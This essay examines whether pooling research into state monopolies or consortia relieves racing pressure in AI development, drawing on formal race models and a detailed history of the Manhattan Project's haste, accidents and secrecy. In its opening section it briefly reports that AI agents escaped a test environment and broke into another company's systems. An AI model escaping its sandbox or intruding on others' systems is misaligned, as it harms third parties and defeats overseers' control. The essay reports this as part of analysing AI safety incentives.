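# What Nationalized and Consortium Research Programs Show About Relieving Racing Pressure

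## How races arise and how pooling is supposed to calm them

A technology race is a contest in which several developers pursue the same goal and whoever reaches it first takes most of the reward. Companies race for markets, states for weapons, scientists for the credit of a discovery. Races can bring useful things sooner. They also produce racing pressure, the incentive to cut time or care because a rival may get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety in exchange for competitive advantage. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most thinking tasks at least as well as people can.)

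People who build AI now describe this pressure themselves. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, had reasoned the same way when the company loosened its own safety rules. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

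One proposed remedy is pooling, which merges some or all of the rivals' work into one shared effort. Proponents argue that commercial developers hurry because slower firms lose customers and investors, so removing the competition for profit would let them slow down and take more care. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for a mild version in which competing laboratories share safety tests, information and resources. Bolder versions would put all advanced AI research under one state or international body.

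Governments and firms have tried such arrangements with other technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb through a state monopoly, the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union responded with its own bomb project, and the American weapons laboratories kept working after the war. American chipmakers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and European aircraft makers combined in Airbus. Groups of states run the particle physics laboratory CERN and are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Whether these arrangements reduced the pressure to rush depends a good deal on what had caused it.

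### Four sources of haste

The argument for pooling addresses racing driven by profit. Such racing is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone might be safer if all AI companies slowed together, but a laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. The call drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused because, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, none could be confident that the others would follow.

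The pressure to race is strong, but a firm can still pause some of its work after an alarming incident with its own systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced development after its AI agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Rivalry between states also creates racing pressure, and merging companies does not remove it. The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). States are also harder to restrain than firms. Regulation can sometimes stop competitors within a country from lowering one another's standards, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple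 Risk of an AI Race* that this becomes difficult when the competitors have no government above them.

Prestige also drives races, and its effects have been measured unusually well. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores each one for quality. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential from what a scientist could have known about the protein beforehand. Researchers finished projects at the 90th percentile of potential more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

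High-potential proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded teams that had less reason to hurry. These teams' mission was to cover a wide variety of proteins, and they published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among them, so changing what the job rewarded apparently reduced the haste. Removing the profit motive would not have removed it, because the scientists who rushed worked in universities as well as in industry and feared losing credit for being first.

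Belief matters as much as actual rivalry. Scientists overestimate how much they lose by coming second, and Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, that they imagine catastrophic losses when the real losses are probably not catastrophic. A developer can race against a competitor that is far behind or does not intend to race.

Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date, whether it comes from a rival, a war, a budget or a political promise. Racing is one of several causes, so a program without competitors may still face schedule pressure. For example, a minister may have promised a date, or a legislature may withdraw the money if nothing works by spring.

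### Three ways to pool

A state monopoly is a state-run program with no permitted competitor at home. The government funds, owns and directs the research, though private contractors may do much of the work. It can create the monopoly by taking ownership of private firms or their assets, which is called nationalization, or by building its own organization.

In a partial consortium, several firms or states own or fund a joint body and may keep competing outside it. They often limit it to precompetitive research, which comes before the products they compete on. A full international project makes one shared effort the only serious one. The best-known design is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers now want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI.

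These arrangements act on different kinds of haste. On paper, before any look at the record, one would expect roughly the following.

| Arrangement | Profit | Rival states | Prestige | Deadlines and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | Gone inside the country, except among contractors | Stay, and may become more alarmed | Stays | Stay, with the government setting them |
| Partial consortium | Weaker for the shared work only | Stay, unless they are members | Stays | Stay, since sponsors expect results |
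| Full international project | Mostly gone | Gone among members | Stays among scientists and nations | Stay, and many treasuries must agree |

Only the first column answers to the claim as its supporters usually put it.

### A model of the race

The standard formal treatment comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore lower a team's score, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by choosing a low enough safety level.

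The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins instead. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the lead D is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The leader has chosen some safety level s, and the follower has two options.

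- It can let the leader win. The leader's project succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can undercut. To get the higher score it must bring its own safety just below s − D, and since it then wins, its expected payoff is about s − D.

The follower holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D. Subtracting s from both sides and changing signs gives es ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

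For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of up to s = 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. At s = 0.5, the follower expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from holding back and about 0.3 from undercutting. If the leader chose s = 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would expect from holding back. If enmity rises to 1 and the teams' abilities stay the same, the leader can only go up to s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

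Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ describes a technology in which skill matters far more than risk-taking, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) glosses it as meaning that a firm gives up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety. With µ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities known to all, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for five teams and 42% for two. These figures are not forecasts of anything. They do show why the paper recommends pooling, and it does so twice over: merging teams reduces the number of competitors, and joint projects may reduce the enmity between those that remain. (There is an exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is then less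 likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

### A longer lead and a more frightened rival

Merging does not always both widen the lead and lower enmity. Suppose the leading firm in one country is 0.2 ahead of a domestic competitor and 0.4 ahead of a foreign one, and enmity among all three is 0.4. The domestic competitor is closer, so it limits the safety level the leader can maintain to s = 0.5. If the two domestic firms merge, and the result is exactly as capable as the better of them, the nearest rival is the foreign firm, 0.4 behind. The merged project can then maintain complete safety if enmity stays at 0.4.

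If the foreign competitor belongs to a hostile state, however, that state may see the merger as the start of a weapons program. If enmity rises to 1, the sustainable level of safety is 0.4, lower than before the merger. In this example, the merger improves safety only if enmity stays below 0.8. The averages show the same pattern, with two teams at enmity 1 facing a 67% chance of disaster, about the same as five teams at enmity 0.5. The formula uses the follower's enmity, so the result depends on how much the rival expects to suffer if the national project succeeds, however good the project's intentions are.

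Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how an American national project could both relieve racing pressure and add to it. Centralizing the work could extend the country's lead and give it "more breathing room", but it could also alarm other nations and draw China into an arms race or provoke it to threaten sabotage. They think such a project is too dangerous to pursue.

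The model also assumes that a leader who can be more careful will be. It gives the leader no other use for its lead, so the whole lead goes to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a strong American lead so that the country could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this presupposes a government for which safety is an important goal, and they find little sign of one in an administration that has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance. This seems right, and it applies to companies and consortia too. A lead lets them take more care with less risk of being overtaken, but they may prefer to extend it.

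### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues present their model as simple. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, and it leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. That omission is awkward because the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues discuss, expresses something close to that preference.

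The race is also a single round in which each team picks a safety level, the highest score wins, and no team can watch a rival and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader gets some distance ahead of safety knowledge, then stops and waits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Profit competition therefore does not always produce a race, and competitors that fear disaster enough might slow down without merging.

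A simpler game has the same three zones. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe work in each round. Unsafe work is one and a half times as fast but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. For a race of this kind, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that always works safely with one that never does. If constant unsafe work carries less than about a 52% chance of ruin, both companies work unsafely. Above about 92%, both work safely, and between those figures either outcome is stable. Even though each company endangers only itself, the risk must be very high before safe work becomes the only stable choice.

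The models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because teams that know they are close together take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm that can advance unseen can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a slow pace more tempting. The results differ because knowledge of a close rival only adds to the fear in a one-time contest, whereas over several years it also lets each side check that the other has slowed. Large research programs take years, so the second result is probably the better guide to them, though neither model includes secrecy's effect on work inside a laboratory.

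The model's most serious limitation for judging pooling is that it treats rivals as the only cause of haste. A team with no rivals loses nothing by choosing full safety (s = 1), so a complete monopoly is perfectly safe under its assumptions. The model leaves out deadlines, annual budgets and careers. It also leaves out safety culture, meaning how an organization weighs hazards against output in practice, including whether its staff can stop the work. Only actual programs can show whether a real monopoly behaves like the one in the model.

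### What to ask of the historical programs

Three questions bear on the claim, and they apply to every program alike.

1. Did removing or pooling profit competition slow or steady the work? Slowness alone is weak evidence, since a project can be late because it is careful or because its members cannot agree. What the people in charge did when speed and caution conflicted is more telling.
2. How did safety fare? Accidents and exposures count here, and so does the question of who could halt the work. An independent regulator, a safety authority that can stop work and does not answer to those who run it, may matter more than who owns the laboratory.
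3. What did secrecy cost? State programs in particular tend to use compartmentalization, which gives each worker only the information that his or her own task requires. It may protect a lead. It may also keep a hazard known in one building from the people exposed to it in the next.

The answers need careful handling because these programs are not a random sample. Governments take over research when they already think it urgent, dangerous or too expensive for private firms, so a state program's haste may come from the emergency that created it. Firms form consortia when they are in trouble, and some would have recovered without one. The sample also favors famous programs such as the bomb projects and CERN, because most pooled efforts that failed early left no histories. The people who run a secret program also control the record of its accidents, at least for some decades.

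The large programs also lack the comparisons and experimental evidence that Hill and Stein had. There are only a handful of these programs, and they differ in technology, decade, country and purpose all at once. No competing companies, for example, ran a second Manhattan Project during the same war. Hill and Stein could compare many similar projects, each with an objective quality score, and they had a group of scientists doing the same kind of work under a weaker incentive to be first. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, and found that researchers who believed the competition was fierce worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

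These cases are therefore more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. One state monopoly that hurried and cut corners is enough to show that ending profit competition does not guarantee care, but a careful one is much weaker evidence that ending it helps, since it might have been careful under any owner.

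## The Manhattan Project: a state monopoly that hurried

The Manhattan Project, which worked in secret during the Second World War, came about as close as a real program can to the complete monopoly in the race model. No American company was trying to build a bomb, so none could lose a market by working slowly. The project was still one of the fastest large engineering efforts in history, and to keep to its schedule it skipped steps that manufacturers normally consider essential.

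### Army command, private contractors

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. The American response was slow. Roosevelt appointed a committee that *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes as badly run and short of resources. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received an important British report on the feasibility of a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

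The Army took over in the summer of 1942 and on September 17 gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. From then on, scientists played a supporting role in an Army-run construction enterprise, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. A small committee from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office supervised Groves, but no independent regulator could stop the work.

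Most of the money went to factories. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium and took about 60% of the budget. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and took about 20%. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took about 4%. Private firms built and operated the factories under contract, while universities did much of the research.

The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, had almost nothing to gain financially. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's public account of the project, reprinted by Atomic Archive, describes a contract that reimbursed DuPont's costs and paid it a fixed fee of one dollar. DuPont had insisted on working without profit or patents because, Gosling explains, it was still stung by accusations that it had profiteered during the First World War. It also promised to stay out of the bomb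 business afterward.

DuPont did not want the job at first because its managers feared an accident that could devastate the surrounding area. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves won them over by appealing to patriotism. They also asked the government for as much protection against losses as possible, because nobody could predict the hazards. The contract therefore removed most of the company's financial risk along with its profit. This matters for the argument about pooling because the arrangement took away a commercial reason for caution, the fear of paying for an accident, along with the commercial reason to hurry. DuPont still had its reputation to protect, and its engineers often argued for more preparation than the scientists wanted.

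### Buying time with money

Ord divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the first bombs into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The government spent about $15 million before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after it. That is a rise from roughly $0.4 million a month to $50 million a month. At its peak in 1944 the program used about 0.4% of US gross domestic product, and in June of that year its contractors employed a little over 125,000 people. (Gosling gives a higher total cost, about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.)

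These sums were enormous for a research program, but Ord calculates that the whole program cost only as much as nine days of American war spending. This let Groves openly treat money as plentiful and time as scarce. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a reactor design. He told them that wrong decisions were better than no decisions, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one.

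The same reasoning applied to the bomb's explosive material. Uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes immense effort. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but it must first be made in a reactor, and in early 1942 no reactor had yet worked. Scientists were considering three ways to separate uranium and one way to make plutonium. An advisory committee could not tell which was best, so in May it recommended pushing all four toward full production. The project dropped one of them, the centrifuge, in November and later added thermal diffusion to help the rest.

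Parallel work was wasteful but reduced the chance that one failure would stop the program. It also allowed Groves to move resources to whichever part was falling behind. The uranium and plutonium bombs posed very different technical problems, yet the United States dropped them only three days apart, on August 6 and 9, 1945. Ord attributes the close timing partly to coincidence and partly to strict timetabling.

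Other shortcuts were riskier. A manufacturer normally builds a pilot plant, a small working version of a factory, to find faults before building the real one. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to take all three surviving methods straight to full scale. DuPont later pressed for an intermediate plutonium plant at Oak Ridge and got it, but the electromagnetic uranium plant, Y-12, went ahead without a pilot plant. In January 1943 Groves stunned Y-12's contractors by demanding that the first unit, a ring of 96 vacuum tanks, be running by July 1.

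The first unit started up that autumn, months behind the deadline. Its tanks leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, operators made frequent mistakes, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed many of these faults more cheaply, but building one would have taken time, so it is hard to say how much time skipping it saved.

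Competition also continued inside the monopoly. Berkeley, Columbia and other universities were developing rival ways to separate uranium, and their scientists knew that the meetings of November 1942 would decide which methods survived. Gosling writes that "keen competition among the institutions" added to the urgency of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley work, repeatedly lobbied Groves to enlarge the plant that used his method. The scientists wanted their own method to win even though they had no customers to compete for, much like the structural biologists who rushed to be first with a protein.

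### The rival disappears and the work goes on

Many scientists said they joined mainly out of fear of Germany. This fear was reasonable, because Germans had discovered fission, and Germany had a head start in organized uranium research and had captured the world's main plant for heavy water, a material useful in reactors. But fear of a rival does not seem to have set the pace of the work. If it had, the work should have been fast from 1939 and slower once Germany was no longer a rival.

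| Period | What was known or feared about Germany | What the American program did |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 to September 1942 | Scientists feared that Germany was ahead | Spent about $15 million |
| September 1942 to November 1944 | The fear continued, with little hard evidence | Spent most of its $1.8 billion and built the factories |
| November 1944 to May 1945 | Investigators found no German bomb in prospect | Kept building and increased production |
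| May to August 1945 | Germany had surrendered | Tested a bomb and dropped two on Japan |

The project sped up in 1942 more because of America's entry into the war and Groves's appointment than because of news about Germany. That March, Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush that time was "very much of the essence". Despite the stakes, the Americans and British did little spying on the German program until late in the war. Ord finds this hard to explain, since they put great effort into sabotaging its heavy water supply.

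The Alsos mission, a US Army unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence of German atomic work, finally settled whether Germany was close to a bomb. In Italy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, its officers spoke to two physicists who thought a German bomb would take at least a decade. Better evidence than these opinions came in November 1944 from Strasbourg, in eastern France, where the Germans had installed leading scientists at the university. The captured scientists would not talk, but according to HistoryNet, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes his conclusion that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

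The American program did not slow down. Hanford's second and third reactors started in December 1944 and February 1945, and Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant received its first uranium in January 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, resigned after a British colleague told him in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from explaining his decision to his colleagues.

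One resignation does not prove that everyone else wanted to continue. Compartmentalization kept many workers from knowing what they were building, let alone what Alsos had found. Senior people did know, however, and stopping was possible. The project did not ask at the start for enough money to finish, but Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief aide, said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3* that it always kept enough to pay its existing commitments and close everything down.

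### What replaced Germany

The war with Japan gave the project a new deadline. Ord says the schedule depended on estimates of how long the war would last, because the government wanted the bomb in time to affect it. Until late 1944, the worry within the project was that Germany would finish a bomb first, but after that it was that the war would end before the bomb was ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says the program's goal gradually changed from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon as its attention moved from Germany to Japan.

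The project's leaders also had to justify the money. In the spring of 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write the letter to Roosevelt, met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress would want to know what the money had bought. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use a bomb, since the money was gone either way. The story is one man's memory, and it concerns the use of the bomb more than the pace of the work, but it describes a pressure that a state program can hardly avoid. Groves and his superiors would have had to answer to Congress much as a company answers to its investors.

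Some American officials already regarded the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, as a future opponent. Ord lists two motives for using the bomb that concerned the Soviets: to end the war before they could claim a larger role in Japan, and to show American strength before the postwar settlement in Europe. Both gave the United States a reason to finish quickly even when it had a large lead over the Soviets, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out.

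Momentum may be enough to explain much of it. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, judge that by 1944 the program's cost and complexity had put stopping out of the question. About half of all the spending came in 1944 alone, so by the time of Goudsmit's discovery most of the money was gone and the bombs were comparatively cheap to finish. That can explain why the government completed the project, but not why it did so at the same speed.

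### The German program

Germany's uranium research was also a state effort, but it never grew into an industrial program. The German Army took charge of it in September 1939, well before the American Army became involved in its own country's research. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army handed the uranium work to a civilian research council in early 1942. By June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded that developing an atomic bomb was futile.

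Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, argues that they made as much progress as they could with the people and materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in Germany properly worked out how a bomb would function, something two refugee physicists in Britain had done in a few days in 1940. They estimate that the whole uranium project cost about 10 million marks. Over roughly the same period, Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket.

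Germany and the United States had similar fears and similar control over research, but they chose very different speeds. German leaders thought a bomb would come too late to matter, while the Americans thought theirs might come in time. Safety had little to do with the choice, and the slower German project still had a reactor accident. When the German state did hurry, on the V-2, it used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, a third of whom died. That brutality came from the regime, so we can learn little from it about public ownership in a democracy, but it shows that state control alone does not make hurried work humane.

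### Was the race a mistake?

The researcher Haydn Belfield argues that the American sprint rested on a mistake, an argument also made in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Scientists such as Szilard pressed for a bomb because they believed they were racing Germany, but Germany decided against a full program in 1942, and no other country had a serious one during the war. On this view, the sprint did not deter a German bomb, and its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, using resources that the United States could have spent on other war production.

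Einstein came close to this view in 1947, when he said he would have "done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

The obvious reply is that he could not have known, and a precaution is not a mistake just because the danger never materialized. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the program in 1942 on the little intelligence they had. Ord also thinks racing was reasonable, because the worst outcome was a Nazi monopoly on the bomb and Germany had the industrial capacity to try to build one. Popp and colleagues are more doubtful about that capacity, but even they think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive program by mid-1940.

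This defense has merit, but it assumes that the shortage of evidence was unavoidable. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb program would have needed. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who followed this literature in Britain for the first few years of the war, concluded that Germany had no crash program. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to a project security officer about a German paper whose authors seemed not to know something essential to building a bomb. He warned that the ignorance might be faked, and no careful intelligence officer could have relied on journals alone. Still, the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, although doing so would have cost almost nothing compared with Oak Ridge.

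The argument from ignorance justifies starting in 1942 much better than it justifies keeping up the same pace after November 1944. By then the United States had good evidence that it had no German competitor, and Groves had the authority to change the schedule. A company in a market race can at least argue that its rivals would overtake it if it paused, but Groves could no longer argue this about Germany.

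### Safety at full speed

The project took some dangers seriously, especially those that could destroy a factory or poison a district. Its planners put the Oak Ridge plants in separate valleys, away from the town, partly to contain explosions. They moved the planned large-scale production of plutonium from Oak Ridge to Hanford, a remote site of nearly half a million acres, partly because Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville. They wanted no other facility within four miles of the plants that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, and they wanted towns and highways several miles farther away.

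Used reactor fuel was too radioactive for workers to handle directly, so the separation plants had thick concrete walls and operators worked by remote control, watching on early closed-circuit television. The project filtered the exhaust gases and stored the liquid waste in underground tanks. Its leaders also worried about slow poisoning. *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, a set of extracts about the DuPont contract, takes its title from the watch-dial painters of the First World War, whom radium had poisoned. Roosevelt personally approved a letter accepting the government's responsibility for the unusual hazards of DuPont's work.

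Most of these protections were part of a plant's design or location, so they did not slow daily work much. The project was less cautious when caution threatened the schedule. In the autumn of 1942 its scientific committee agreed that the first experimental reactor should be in a forest outside Chicago. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, had it built under the grandstand of a university sports field instead, without telling the committee or Groves. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists spent several days checking the calculations and let the experiment go ahead. It worked safely on December 2. The calculations were sound, but Groves and the scientists checked them only after construction had begun in the middle of a large city.

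The clearest case of people dying under schedule pressure came in Philadelphia. By the spring of 1944 the main uranium plants were in serious trouble, and Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, a method the Navy had been developing. Liquid uranium hexafluoride flows through a column between a hot surface and a cold one, which slightly concentrates the lighter uranium isotope. The Navy was building a plant with 100 columns in Philadelphia. Groves ordered one with 2,142 columns at Oak Ridge and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running.

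The Army needed people to learn the process. According to an article from the Y-12 National Security Complex (2013), officers asked ten soldiers to volunteer for a dangerous job testing an untried process and told them very little else. The officers said anyone who did not want the job could leave the room, but none left. On September 2, 1944, within a week of the group's arrival in Philadelphia, two civilian engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were trying to clear a blocked tube there. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Douglas Paul Meigs* says the pipes held liquid uranium hexafluoride and high-pressure steam. The system exploded, killing both men and injuring Arnold Kramish, one of the soldiers. According to the museum's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*, a cloud of uranium hexafluoride spread over much of the Navy Yard.

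A slower program might have lost them too, since that mixture is dangerous however slowly the work is done. But the ninety-day deadline left little time to learn about the equipment on a small scale before building it on a large one. The benefit was small, since Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* cites an estimate that the Oak Ridge thermal diffusion plant made the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available one week sooner.

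### Two deaths after the victory

The two best-known accidents happened at Los Alamos, in experiments on how much plutonium it takes to sustain a chain reaction. A piece of plutonium becomes critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split. A smaller piece can become critical if a surrounding material reflects escaping neutrons back into it. Physicists measured this effect by adding the material a little at a time and watching the neutron counters. If they added too much, the chain reaction could grow out of control in a fraction of a second and release a burst of radiation, though not a nuclear explosion.

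The physicists knew that a criticality accident could happen. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists two accidental bursts at Los Alamos, in February and June 1945, before anyone had died of one. The physicists still kept assembling some of their criticality experiments by hand.

On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, with only an Army guard present. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled back his hand, and the brick slipped and fell onto the center of the pile. He pushed it off and began taking the stack apart, but he had already received about 510 rem, a dose that is often fatal. He died 28 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

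Japan had announced its surrender six days before the accident. Los Alamos was still working much as it had during the war, so wartime haste may explain some of what happened. In October its scientists repeated the experiment to measure the dose Daghlian had received, so they had studied the accident in some detail before the next one.

On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing several colleagues how to assemble the same plutonium sphere, this time with two half-shells of beryllium around it. He held the upper shell with his left thumb in an opening at the top and lowered it toward the lower one. One edge was already touching, and only the tip of a screwdriver held up the other. The upper shell dropped, and the assembly gave off a burst of radiation before Slotin could take it apart. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between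 37 and 360 rem.

Slotin was using the screwdriver in a demonstration nine months after the war ended, so neither a German rival nor a wartime deadline explains it. Daghlian's death had already shown what one slip of the hand could do. Physicists surely used the method partly because it was convenient and partly because they had done it many times without harm and felt confident. Haste may still have contributed indirectly, if they picked up these habits when speed mattered most and then kept them. The laboratory had nine months between the accidents to require a safer method, and nobody outside it had the authority to insist. A safer method was not complicated. In later critical experiments at Los Alamos's Pajarito site, operators stood a quarter of a mile away, and the accidental bursts of radiation there did them no harm.

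## What secrecy cost the American atomic program

Unlike the physicists who died at Los Alamos, many people elsewhere in the project handled nuclear materials without knowing what a critical mass was or what it could do to them, because the Army had decided that their jobs did not require that knowledge. Groves compartmentalized the project and restricted even the words workers could use. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge in October 1943, could refer to uranium only by the code name "Tuballoy" and risked prison if he used the real name, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

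### The rule and its exceptions

The official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes subdividing information as the normal military way to protect secrets. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what they were doing at all (Feynman, *Los Alamos From Below*).

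The Army wanted to keep the enemy from learning about the project and to preserve the element of surprise, according to a volume of the project's own history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Limiting what each worker knew also limited the damage that any one careless or disloyal worker could do. In his memoirs, Groves added that people who knew only their own jobs would stick to them.

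Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its scientists faced problems that nobody could list in advance, and they had to finish the bomb's design by the time the factories had produced enough explosive material. Hawkins and his co-authors considered free communication inside the laboratory indispensable. The remote site made this easier for the Army to accept, because cliffs and distance would keep secrets from spreading through the scientists' friends and colleagues. Communication with other sites was still restricted.

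Groves also bent his rules when they got in his way. Under the usual security checks he could not have hired some of the best physicists, who were citizens of enemy countries. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist, recalls in *A Mind Always in Motion* (1993) that Groves had the scientists vouch for one another instead. An intelligence officer proposed that they swear on their honor, but Groves preferred their scientific reputations, which he thought were all they cared about. Segrè swore to the loyalty of Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor.

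### Did it slow the work?

Segrè says the scientists regarded compartmentalization as "catastrophic" because people inventing a new technology often need information from subjects that seem unrelated to it. In his view, the officers could not see this.

Feynman's computing group provides the nearest thing to a measurement of how much secrecy slowed the work. The Army had picked technically gifted young men and set them to work on IBM punched-card machines, calculating how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the work to them. They began working nights, needed no supervision and invented better procedures, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

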